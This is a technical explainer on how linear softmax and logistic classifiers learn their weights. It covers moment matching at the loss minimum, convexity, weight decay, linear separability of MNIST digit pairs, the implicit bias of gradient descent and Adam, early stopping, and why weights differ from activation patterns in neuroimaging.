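Some pixels near the corners are blank in every training image. The derivative of the loss for each of their weights is the error times zero, so training leaves these weights at their starting values, whether zero or random. If the values are random, as is the default in common software libraries, the finished template has meaningless speckle in the corners. These leftover values are one likely source of the noisy border in the template for threes and sevens described earlier.

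The speckle has no effect on images like those in the training set, but if a digit in a new image extends into a corner, the random weights there count towards its score. Irie and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where an input has no overlap with any training input, the initial weights alone determine the output.

### What is true at the minimum

Training has reached a minimum of the loss when the derivatives for all the weights are zero. Summing (*p*_*k* − *y*_*k*)*x* over the training examples and setting the result to zero gives, for every class *k*,

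Σ *p*_*k* *x* = Σ *y*_*k* *x*.

The left side is the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its predicted probability of belonging to the class. The right side is the sum of the inputs that do belong to the class. On MNIST, weighting all 60,000 images by their predicted probability of being a 3 and adding them up gives exactly the same image as adding up the actual 3s.

Rosenberg's *Logistic/Softmax Regression by Moment Matching* illustrates the condition with a model that predicts whether people like ice cream, where one feature is whether they have red hair. Suppose 40 people in the training data have red hair and 30 of them like ice cream. The predicted probabilities for these 40 people must add up to exactly 30, whatever other features the model has. For the bias, the condition is that the predicted probabilities of a class add up to the number of its examples, so the probabilities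 of the digit 5 over the MNIST training set would add up to 5,421.

The condition holds for every feature, even one with a weight of zero. A zero weight at the minimum means that the other weights already produce the right total for that feature, so the feature and the class may still be related. The condition doesn't have to hold for combinations of features, such as red-haired people over 60, unless the model has a feature for that combination.

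Many models could match these totals. *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) shows that minimizing cross-entropy picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose probabilities are as even as the totals allow. Its example is a translator who renders the English word "in" as one of five French phrases. If nothing else is known, the most even model gives each phrase a probability of one fifth. If the translator is known to choose *dans* or *à* half the time, the model gives those two a quarter each and the other three a sixth each. A softmax classifier does the same with its feature totals, so its probabilities are no more extreme than matching those totals requires.

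Sometimes no finite weights satisfy the condition, as Berger and colleagues mention in a footnote. Suppose "unsubscribe" appears only in promotions. The predicted probabilities of work, summed over the messages containing that word, would then have to equal zero, but softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Training can always lower the loss by raising the weight of "unsubscribe" for promotion, so the weight keeps growing. Weights also keep growing when a flat boundary separates the classes completely.

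### Convexity

The loss of a linear classifier is convex, which means that it never curves downwards along any straight line through the space of possible weights. To see why, imagine moving all the weights along such a line at a constant speed. Each logit is a weighted sum, so it also changes at a constant rate, *v*_*k*. In the formula for the loss, the term −*z*_*c* then has no curvature. The curvature of the logarithm of the summed exponentials works out as

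Σ *p*_*k* *v*_*k*² − (Σ *p*_*k* *v*_*k*)².

This is the variance of the rates when class *k* has probability *p*_*k*, and a variance can't be negative. Adding up the losses of many examples keeps the total convex.

The curvature is zero only if the logits of each training example all change at the same rate. That happens when the same numbers are added to every row, or when only the weights of blank pixels change. Neither change affects any probability on the training data, so all minima give the same predictions there. *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2025) shows that the logistic loss for two classes has a single minimum if no flat boundary separates the classes and the data has full rank, meaning no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The loss is then strictly convex and rises without limit as the weights grow in any direction.

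Under the same conditions, training to the minimum on the same data gives the same differences between rows, whatever the random start. This helps anyone who reads the weights, because a large weight then comes from the data and the loss and would reappear if someone retrained the model.

The argument fails for a network with a hidden layer, because its logits are not linear in all its weights jointly. Even for two layers with no activation between them, the loss is convex in the product of the two weight matrices but not in the two matrices jointly. Deep networks that start from different initial weights usually end up with different trained weights, so a pattern in one network may be missing from another.

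Engineers often stop training a linear classifier before it reaches the minimum, so its weights still depend on where training started and how many steps it ran. Convexity also doesn't guarantee that the minimum is a good classifier. On XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on, the minimum gives both answers a probability of one half for every combination of inputs.

### Weight decay

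Engineers often add a penalty for large weights to the average loss. In weight decay, the penalty is *λ*/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where *λ* is a small constant. Its derivative for a weight *w* is *λw*, so each step multiplies the weight by 1 − *ηλ* in addition to the usual change. With a learning rate *η* of 0.1 and a *λ* of 0.01, this factor is 0.999. In batches of 32 images, one pass through MNIST takes 1,875 steps, which reduces the weight of a pixel that is blank in every image to about 15 percent of its initial value. The contributions of old training examples fade at the same rate, whereas without weight decay they would not fade.

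At the minimum, the shrinking and the average change from the examples cancel out:

*λ* × row *k* = average of (*y*_*k* − *p*_*k*)*x* over the training set.

With this penalty, each row is a sum of training inputs weighted by the errors that remain after training, regardless of the starting values or the order of the steps. A blank pixel has a weight of exactly zero, and each feature's weights sum to zero across the classes. The University of Edinburgh's course notes on softmax regression point out that a penalty of this kind makes the best weights unique. It also keeps the weights finite when a flat boundary can separate the classes.

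Weight decay means that the totals no longer match. *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual of the software library scikit-learn, calls the match the "balance property" and attributes it to logistic regression without a penalty. With weight decay, each weight equals the remaining mismatch divided by *λ*. If *λ* is 0.01 and a pixel has a weight of 0.5 for the digit 3, the total brightness at that pixel is higher for the real threes than for the predicted ones, by 0.005 per training image. Engineers usually don't apply weight decay to the biases, so the predicted number of examples in each class still matches the real number.

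The size of a weight therefore depends partly on *λ*, so comparing weights between classifiers trained with different penalties makes little sense. Very strong decay makes all the weights small, which keeps the predicted probabilities close to the class frequencies. By the formula above, each row is then proportional to the class average minus the overall average, which is the template from the first step of training. Weaker decay lets the rows reflect more of the details that separate similar digits.

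Weight decay also makes predictions depend on the units of the features. Switching a feature from metres to centimetres divides the weight it needs for the same effect by 100. Without weight decay, this changes no prediction. With weight decay, the smaller weight incurs a much smaller penalty, so the classifier can rely on the feature more.

### Other training rules

Other training rules also add multiples of the input to the rows, but they choose the multiples differently. The table compares four rules on the message with two "offers" and one "meeting", again with work as the correct class. Each number is the multiple of the input that one step adds to the row, before scaling by the learning rate. The last column gives the multiple for the work row when the message has five "offers" instead of two, which makes the classifier almost certain that the message is a promotion.

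| rule | promotion | work | personal | work, five "offers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | −0.725 | 0.733 | −0.008 | 0.999 |
| perceptron | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| squared error on logits | −3 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| squared error after softmax | −0.286 | 0.284 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The perceptron rule changes the weights only after a wrong answer. It adds the input to the row of the correct class and subtracts it from the row of the class it wrongly predicted. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step brings the promotion logit to 2.4 and the work logit to 2.6. The answer is now right, so the rule makes no further change for this message, whereas cross-entropy would keep widening the gap. A perceptron's rows are therefore sums of the examples it got wrong during training, and they depend on the order of those examples. If no flat boundary separates the classes, the weights never stop changing, because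 at least one example is always misclassified.

Squared error on the logits treats the labels 1 and 0 as targets for the raw scores. According to lecture notes from UC San Diego, its gradient has the same form as that of cross-entropy, prediction minus target. But the prediction is now the logit itself, so a training step lowers the correct class's logit whenever it is above 1. This happens to the work logit, which is 2. The step still helps in this case because it lowers the promotion logit three times as much.

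If squared error is applied after softmax, to the probabilities, a classifier that is confidently wrong learns very slowly. In the message with five "offers", the classifier gives work, the correct class, a probability of only 0.0009, yet the change to the work row is about 550 times smaller than with cross-entropy. This is because softmax is almost flat when a probability is close to 0 or 1. The correct class's probability *p* changes with its logit at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), which is tiny here. Cross-entropy changes with *p* at the rate −1/*p*, which is huge here, and multiplying the two rates gives −(1 − *p*), so the small factor *p* cancels. Squared error has no factor that cancels it.

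Squared error after softmax is also not convex in the weights. Half the sum of the squared errors is at most 1 for one example, and a function that is bounded along a whole line can't be convex unless it is constant along that line. Training from different starting weights may therefore lead to different minima. According to the Edinburgh notes, both losses would recover the true probabilities from unlimited data if the model can represent them, but minimizing cross-entropy, which is the same as maximizing likelihood, recovers them faster.

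Because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, it can get worse even as accuracy improves. The network in Calvin University's notebook, which has a hidden layer, was trained on 800 digits. Between the eleventh and the hundredth pass, its accuracy on 200 other digits rose from 87.0 to 89.5 percent, but its cross-entropy on them also rose, from 0.500 to 0.697, because it gave the correct digit a much lower probability on some images.

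Wrong labels in the training data have a similar effect on a linear classifier's weights. If someone has labelled a clear 7 as a 1, cross-entropy adds almost the full image to the row for 1 on every pass, until the weights make the wrong label likely. Part of the template for 1 may then come from a few such images. With squared error after softmax, the same images would have almost no influence.

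## Linear separability and what it does to the weights

The weights keep growing during cross-entropy training when the training classes are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them without error. When the classes overlap, some errors are unavoidable and the weights usually settle.

### Two classes and many

Two classes are linearly separable if some weights *w* and bias *b* make *w*·*x* + *b* positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. Separability is a property of a particular set of examples, so a small training set can be separable even though the classes it came from overlap.

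The definition can be extended to more than two classes in several ways. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses the one that fits a softmax classifier, where classes are separable if some table of weights gives every example a higher logit for its correct class than for any other class. Hajnal tests two simpler properties on MNIST. Two digits are pairwise separable if a linear boundary can divide one from the other, and a digit is one-vs-rest separable if a linear boundary can divide it from the other nine together.

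If every class is separable from the rest, a perfect softmax classifier exists, because the ten one-vs-rest scores can serve as its logits. A perfect softmax classifier can also exist when some class is not separable from the rest. For example, if three classes have one example each, at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, no single threshold separates the middle class from the other two, but the logits −*x*, 0.5 and *x* classify all three correctly.

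A linear softmax classifier can classify all ten digits perfectly only if every pair of digits is linearly separable. Such a classifier gives every 3 a higher logit for 3 than for 5, and every 5 a higher logit for 5 than for 3. Subtracting the weights and bias for 5 from those for 3 therefore gives a flat boundary that separates the two digits, and the same works for any other pair.

Even when every pair of classes is linearly separable, a single softmax classifier may be unable to separate them all. This can happen with three long, thin classes laid out like the blades of a pinwheel. In the plane, the classifier's three boundaries must meet at one point or run parallel, because wherever the first logit equals the second and the second equals the third, the first also equals the third. If the blades overlap enough as seen from the centre, no such set of boundaries can separate them.

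### Testing for separability

A class's convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of its examples, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For points in the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Two classes are linearly separable exactly when their hulls don't touch. If the hulls touched, some image would be both a weighted average of real 3s and a weighted average of real 5s. The score of a weighted average of images is the same weighted average of their scores, so that image's score would have to be both above and below zero.

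Computing the hulls is impractical for images, because the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of features. The perceptron rule takes much less computation, but it can only confirm that classes are separable, not rule it out. If every input has length 1 or less and the best boundary has a margin of *γ*, meaning that the nearest example is *γ* away from it, the perceptron finds a separating boundary after at most 1/*γ*² corrections, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recall in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*. For a margin of 0.01, the limit is 10,000 corrections. But nobody knows *γ* in advance, so if a perceptron is still making corrections, the data may be inseparable or the perceptron may just need more time.

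Linear programming settles the question either way. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the program looks for any *w* and *b* that satisfy

*y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every example *i*.

Requiring 1 instead of any positive number doesn't exclude any separable classes, because multiplying separating weights by a large enough constant meets the requirement. The solver either finds a boundary or shows that none exists. Hajnal ran this test with the free software CVXPY, and it took between 6 and 25 seconds for each pair of digits in the MNIST training set.

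### How many points a flat boundary can separate

Separability is less impressive when the classifier has many weights and there are few examples. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings of *N* points a linear classifier with *d* weights, including the bias, can reproduce. With two possible labels, there are 2^*N* labellings in total. The count assumes that the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line.

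Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Let *C*(*N*, *d*) be the number of separable labellings, and add one more point. If a boundary for the old points can pass exactly through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one degree of freedom, so *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) of the old labellings count twice:

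*C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1).

Working this out from a single point, which has two labellings, gives

*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1)].

A linear boundary in the plane has two weights and a bias, so *d* is 3. It can reproduce all 8 labellings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot reproduce are the XOR labellings, in which opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

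Exactly half of all labellings are separable when *N* = 2*d*, so Cover gave a linear classifier a capacity of two random points per weight. If points with coin-flip labels are added one at a time, the average number a linear boundary can separate before failure is also 2*d*. With many weights, the fraction of separable labellings falls abruptly around this number. A boundary between two MNIST digits has 785 weights, including the bias. By Cover's formula, it can reproduce nearly every labelling of 1,400 points in general position, half the labellings of 1,570 points, and about one in 100,000 of the labellings of 1,750 points.

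### Is MNIST separable?

Hajnal found conflicting claims about this in the literature, and the tests show why. In the training set, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are separable, all except 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9. The digits 0, 1 and 6 are each separable from every other digit individually, but no digit is separable from the other nine combined. The convex hull of nine digits contains not only the hull of each digit but also mixtures of different digits, such as part 2 and part 9, so it can intersect the hull of the zeros even if none of the nine separate hulls does.

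No ten-class linear classifier can therefore get every training image right. The pairs 2–3, 5–8 and 4–9 have no digit in common, and each forces at least one error among its own images, so any linear classifier gets at least three of the 60,000 training images wrong. In practice, linear classifiers do much worse, getting only about 88 to 90 percent of the test images right. Inseparability alone doesn't explain an error rate that high, since a single stray image can make a pair inseparable.

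In the smaller test set, all 45 pairs of digits are separable, and every digit except 5, 8 and 9 is separable from the rest. These results don't establish whether one ten-class linear classifier could get every test image right. Even if one could, finding it would require training on the test images themselves, so it wouldn't contradict the 90 percent accuracy that classifiers reach when trained on other images.

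Hajnal attributes the separability of the test pairs to the small number of images. That must be part of the reason, since the same seven pairs are not separable in the larger training set. But it can't be the whole reason, because even the smallest test pair, 5 and 6, has 1,850 images, well above the capacity of 1,570. If the labels were random, the chance of a separating boundary for that pair would be less than one in ten billion. For a typical training pair, with about 12,000 images, it would be less than one in 10^2,000, so the 38 separable pairs are separable because the digits look different.

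The 38 pairs that are separable on the training images stay separable when the test images are added, so for each pair some boundary classifies both sets perfectly. Hajnal concludes that training on the training set alone could in theory find such a boundary. But many boundaries separate the training images, and the loss and the optimizer determine which one training approaches.

### Weights that settle and weights that don't

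On linearly separable data, no finite weights minimize cross-entropy. Doubling a set of separating weights and biases doubles every gap between the correct logit and the others, which makes the correct class more probable for every example. Each doubling therefore lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

The simplest case has one feature, *x*, which is always +1 or −1, no bias, and one weight, *w*, which is the difference between the two classes' rows in the weight matrix. The log-odds of the positive class are then *wx*. Suppose first that every +1 is positive and every −1 is negative. Each example has a loss of log(1 + *e*^−*w*), and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds 1/(1 + *e*^*w*) to the weight at each step. This amount is always above zero, so the weight never stops growing, but the amount shrinks quickly as the weight grows. After *t* steps the weight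 is close to log *t*, because at that size each step adds about 1/*t*, which is the rate at which log *t* grows.

Now suppose that only three in four inputs have the expected label. Those examples still raise the weight, but the others lower it, and the change at each step is 3/4 minus the predicted probability of the expected label. The change reaches zero when that probability is 3/4. The odds are then three to one, so the weight is ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows the weight in both cases, starting from zero.

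| steps | expected label every time | expected label three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.1 |

*Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) studies the second case in a slightly different form. Its dataset has *n* − 1 copies of one input and a single copy of its opposite, all with the same label. At the minimum of the loss, the classifier gives the majority a probability of (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *n* = 4, this is the example in the table. The paper also shows that above a critical learning rate, here 32/3 (about 10.7), gradient descent can't settle at ln 3 and may instead jump back and forth between values.

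The weight of 1.1 means that *x* = +1 makes the positive class three times as likely as the negative one, regardless of the training run. The weight of 6.9 has no such fixed meaning, because it would have been 13.8 after a million steps. A feature that is right 999 times in 1,000 has log-odds of ln 999, which is also 6.9. So we can't tell from the weight alone whether the feature is that reliable and training has finished, or the feature never fails in the training data and training ran for 1,000 steps.

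On separable data, the size of the weights therefore partly reflects how long training ran and with what settings. Even the logarithmic growth depends on a fixed learning rate. In *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026) let the learning rate rise during training and make the loss fall far faster than the usual 1/*t*. The weights must then grow far faster than log *t*, because so small a loss requires large gaps. Zhang and colleagues set the learning rate at each step by dividing a constant *η* by roughly the current loss. After 1/*γ*² steps, the average of the weights so far has a loss of at most *e* to the power of −*γ*²*η*/4. Since *η* can be any size, an engineer can make the weights almost as large as desired within a fixed number of steps.

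### When a finite estimate exists

Statisticians encountered the same problem in logistic regression, where they call the weights that minimize cross-entropy the maximum likelihood estimate. They say this estimate exists if all its components are finite, the definition used in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023).

Albert and Anderson worked out exactly when a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists. Candès and Sur (2018) summarize the theorem for two classes in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. If some boundary classifies every example correctly, there is no finite estimate. If every possible boundary gets at least one example right and at least one wrong, there is a finite estimate. In the remaining case, called quasi-complete separation, some boundary puts no example on the wrong side but has some examples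 lying exactly on it, and there is again no finite estimate.

The earlier example of "unsubscribe", a word that appears only in promotions, is a case of quasi-complete separation. Its weight grows without limit, but the weights of other words can still settle at finite values. The same could happen on MNIST even though the digits overlap. If a pixel near the edge has ink in training images of only one digit, that pixel has no best finite weight.

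A linear program can detect both kinds of separation. Candès and Sur look for the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximize the sum of *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*) while keeping every term at zero or above. If the best sum is greater than zero, the estimate doesn't exist.

That test requires the data. Candès and Sur wanted to predict its result from the number of features *p* and the number of examples *n*, when both are large. If the labels are coin flips, Cover's theorem implies that the classes overlap when *p*/*n* is below 1/2 and are separable when it is above. For normally distributed features, Candès and Sur proved that there is also a sharp threshold when the labels depend on the features, and they gave a formula for it. The threshold falls from 1/2 towards zero as the features become more informative, so a finite estimate requires many more examples per feature when the features are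 strongly predictive. The threshold also falls as one class becomes rarer. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extended the result to other two-class models and a wider family of feature distributions.

Candès and Sur checked the formula on simulated datasets of 4,000 examples. When 90 percent of the examples are in one class and the labels are unrelated to the features, the formula gives a threshold of *p*/*n* = 0.255. The estimate existed in every simulation with *p*/*n* below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. So if a study had 1,000 patients, 900 of them healthy, and 300 irrelevant measurements for each patient, some boundary would very probably separate the sick from the healthy perfectly. The weights would grow for as long as training continued and would contain no information about the disease.

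### The direction of the weights

Although the size of the weights has no limit on separable data, their direction does. Multiplying all the weights and biases by the same positive number changes no predicted class, so for classification only the proportions between them matter. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent with a small enough fixed learning rate, the weights of a two-class classifier follow

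*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + a remainder that grows far more slowly.

Here *ŵ* is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. It points in the maximum-margin direction, so its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The starting weights and the learning rate do not affect this limit.

Each step of training with cross-entropy adds the training inputs to the weights in proportion to their errors, and the error of a correctly classified example is roughly *e* to the minus its score. An example with a score of 5 therefore has an error about 150 times as large as one with a score of 10. Once the weights double, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, add anything noticeable, and their sum determines the direction of the weights.

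In a simulation by Soudry and colleagues, the nearest positive examples were (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the nearest negative examples were their mirror images through the origin. The vector *ŵ* is then (0.5, 0.5), which gives both positive examples a score of exactly 1. In the long run, each weight therefore rises by about 1.15 every time the number of steps grows tenfold. The other 12 points in the dataset were farther from the boundary. Removing all 12 would not change the limit, but moving one of them close to the boundary could.

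Linear separability changes what we can infer about the data from the weights. When classes overlap, every training example has some influence on the weights that minimize the loss. On separable data, two features that are equally typical of a class could still get very different weights, because the few borderline examples differ in only one of them.

The theorem also covers more than two classes, for almost all separable datasets. The weight table converges in direction to the table with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those in which each example's correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1. The rows of this limiting table sum to zero, because otherwise subtracting the average row from each row would reduce the sum of squares without changing the differences between logits.

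Soudry and colleagues leave out the bias. An engineer can add it as the weight of a constant feature, but the theorem's solution then minimizes the sum of the squared weights and the squared bias, so the resulting boundary may not have the widest margin.

The direction of the weights can also take a very long time to approach its limit. The loss falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, but on almost all datasets the distance between the current direction and the limit falls only in proportion to 1/log *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about 1,000 but only halves the remaining error in direction. After an ordinary amount of training, the weights may therefore still depend on their starting values and on examples far from the boundary.

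### Other optimizers favour other directions

The ordinary maximum-margin result is specific to gradient descent, and another optimizer can give different weights on the same data. Suppose every positive example is (2, 1), every negative one is (−2, −1), and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent adds multiples of (2, 1), so the first weight is always twice the second. Sign descent uses only the sign of each derivative and moves each weight by the same fixed amount, so the two weights are always equal. Both classifiers label every example correctly, but for the input (2, 1), the first feature contributes 80 percent of the score under gradient descent and 67 percent under sign descent.

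Adam, a very common optimizer, divides each weight's average gradient by the recent size of that gradient, which makes it similar to sign descent. Fan and colleagues proved that on separable data with any number of classes, both methods tend to maximize the max-norm margin, which is the smallest gap for a given size of the largest weight, if Adam runs without its stability constant and the learning rate decays. Only the largest weight affects how this margin is scaled, so many weights can be equally large without reducing it. They also studied spectral descent, which treats the table of weights as a whole and limits how much it can stretch any input. Spectral descent maximizes the smallest gap for a given maximum stretch.

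Adam includes a small stability constant *ε* in the denominator, 10^−8 by default in PyTorch. Once the gradients are much smaller than *ε*, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes when Adam uses the whole training set at every step. If the learning rate falls as 1/√*t*, Adam starts to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/*ε*), and that square is only about 340 for the default *ε*. But the weights are already large by then, so later steps change their direction slowly. Reaching a given ordinary margin beyond what max-norm solutions offer takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/*ε*, or exponentially if the learning rate falls as 1/*t*. Classifiers trained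 with Adam may therefore stay near the max-norm direction for any realistic length of training.

This holds for Adam on the full training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, when run on one example at a time and without that constant's influence, tends to the same direction as gradient descent. On others, its direction depends on the dataset. The learning-rate schedule also matters. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that Adam's final direction in deep linear networks can depend on the starting weights even if the learning rate is constant. For a single linear layer, their result applies only if the learning rate grows faster than the square root of the number of steps, which is rare in practice.

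Muon, a newer optimizer for large language models, is meant to behave like spectral descent. Its standard version uses a quick approximation and a small stabilizing constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that with these changes, Muon's weights end up pointing in the same direction as gradient descent's on separable data. But for the logistic loss without momentum, the proof requires the learning rate to be below a limit, which is less than one billionth with Muon's default settings and inputs of length 1. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting where Muon's weights point after an ordinary training run.

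Comparing weights also requires the same optimizer. When classes overlap, all these methods usually lead toward the same minimum, the one described earlier. But on separable data, two perfect classifiers can rank the same features differently because one was trained with Adam and the other with gradient descent.

### Early stopping

Since training on separable data has no natural end, someone has to decide when to stop. They usually do this by checking performance on a validation set, labelled examples that training doesn't use. But validation cross-entropy can rise while accuracy improves, as it did in Calvin University's notebook. Soudry and colleagues show that on separable data it rises with log *t* if the maximum-margin boundary gets even one validation example wrong. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the length of its last layer's weights doubled between the 50th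 and the 4,000th pass. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. They recommend watching the error rate instead of the loss.

That advice suits a user who needs only the predicted class. It is riskier when the labels are noisy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) considers classifiers with at least as many features as examples, so the training data is separable even though the classes overlap. If gradient descent runs forever, the loss on new data grows without limit and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount, however many examples there are. If it stops at the right time, the probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the error rate on new data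 also got worse once the classifier fitted all the training labels.

The right stopping time in this theorem depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so in practice it has to be chosen with a validation set. Stopping early resembles weight decay. When the stopping time is suitably matched to the strength of the penalty, the two sets of weights differ in length by a factor of at most about 3.4 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. These limits are loose for reading individual weights, because a feature could still change rank or a small weight could change sign.

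## What a weight does not say about the data, and how people use readable weights

Even if the classes overlap and training has reached the minimum of the loss, a feature with a large weight may have nothing to do with the class. This matters in brain research, where scientists train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and use the weights to see which parts of the brain a task involves. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

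### Large weights on uninformative features

Their simplest example has two channels, or recordings. Channel 1 picks up the brain signal that distinguishes the classes, plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves only the signal, so the best classifier gives the channels weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equally large, although channel 2 contains none of the signal.

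These weights describe the model correctly, since a rise in channel 2 does lower the score. But they don't show that channel 2 contains the signal, because two nonzero weights imply only that at least one of the two channels does.

Statisticians call a feature like channel 2 a suppressor variable. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, define suppressors as features that affect a model's predictions but are statistically independent of the outcome. Activity at a particular time can also be a suppressor. For example, a classifier that detects the brain's response to a picture may compare activity before and after the picture appears, and so give large weights to activity from before there was anything to respond to.

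In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative channel even gets the larger weight. Both classes are normally distributed, with averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and 0 in channel 2, so channel 2 alone can't separate them. Within each class, the variance is 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2. The covariance is −0.30, so when one channel is above its class average, the other tends to be below it.

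Adding *k* times channel 2 to channel 1 leaves the class averages at 1.5 and −1.5, but it changes the spread around them. The variance within each class becomes

1.02 − 0.60*k* + 0.15*k*²,

which is smallest at *k* = 2. The best classifier therefore gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The correlations below come from Haufe and colleagues' sample, and the other two columns follow from the variances.

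| score | correlation with the class | standard deviation within a class | error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| channel 1 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 6.9% |
| channel 2 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 50% |
| channel 1 + 2 × channel 2 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.0% |

Training with cross-entropy would give the same proportions. With enough data from these two classes, the weights would approach 7.1 and 14.3, because those are the true log-odds per unit of each channel.

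Channel 2 gets the larger weight partly because it varies less. The usual remedy for differing scales is to multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation, which gives 1.81 for channel 1 and 0.77 for channel 2. This correctly ranks channel 1 first, but channel 2 still looks almost half as important even though it contains no information about the class.

### From weights to patterns

A weight is the amount by which the score changes with a feature. To find out where a signal is present, Haufe and colleagues instead calculate how much each feature changes with the score. Let *s* = *w*·*x* be the score, with the averages of all features subtracted first. They look for a list of numbers *a*, one per feature, such that

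*x* = *as* + noise,

where the noise is uncorrelated with the score. Multiplying both sides by *s* and averaging over the data removes the noise term, so the average of *xs* equals *a* times the variance of *s*. Since *s* is itself the weighted sum of the features, the average of *xs* is Σ*w*, where Σ is the table of covariances between the features. This gives

*a* = Σ*w* / variance of *s*.

Haufe and colleagues call *a* the activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance of one feature with the score, divided by the score's variance.

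In the Gaussian example, the distance between the class averages adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the variance of channel 1, which becomes 3.27 for the two classes together. Multiplying the covariances by the weights 1 and 2 gives

channel 1: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

channel 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly marks channel 1 as the only one that differs between the classes. In the heartbeat example, the same calculation gives channel 2 an entry of zero, because the heartbeat is no longer in the score.

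If the features are uncorrelated with each other, the calculation only multiplies each weight by a positive number, so zero weights stay zero and the others keep their signs. Haufe and colleagues point out that real brain recordings rarely meet this condition. Images rarely meet it either, because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together.

They also tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels arranged in a grid. The signal made up 10 percent of each recording, a disturbance 60 percent and other noise the rest. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal, but the patterns calculated from the classifiers' weights correlated between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifiers gave large weights to one corner of the grid that contained the disturbance but no signal. These weights were similar in every run, so they would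 have passed a test of statistical significance.

A researcher could often find most of what a pattern contains without a classifier. Haufe and colleagues prove that for a classifier trained by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the class label. With two classes, this makes it proportional to the difference between the class averages. For threes and sevens, the pattern would be the average 3 minus the average 7, up to scale. This result isn't exact for cross-entropy, but the matching totals at its minimum imply a similar one. Without a penalty, each feature's covariance with the predicted probability of a class equals its covariance with the label.

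The pattern also no longer shows how the classifier treats an input. Suppose the sensor for channel 2 breaks and always reads 1. Channel 2 then adds 2 to every score, and the classifier mislabels about 69 percent of the negative class. An engineer could predict this from the weights (1, 2) but not from the pattern (1, 0). Using the pattern as weights would also raise the error rate from 1 to 7 percent.

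Unlike the weights, the pattern depends on the dataset used to calculate it, so the same classifier can have different patterns in two hospitals. The pattern also can't separate processes that occur together. If a task always makes people nervous, channels that pick up nervousness will appear in the pattern along with those that pick up the task itself. A surgeon might consider this an error, but Haufe and colleagues don't, because those channels are related to the task.

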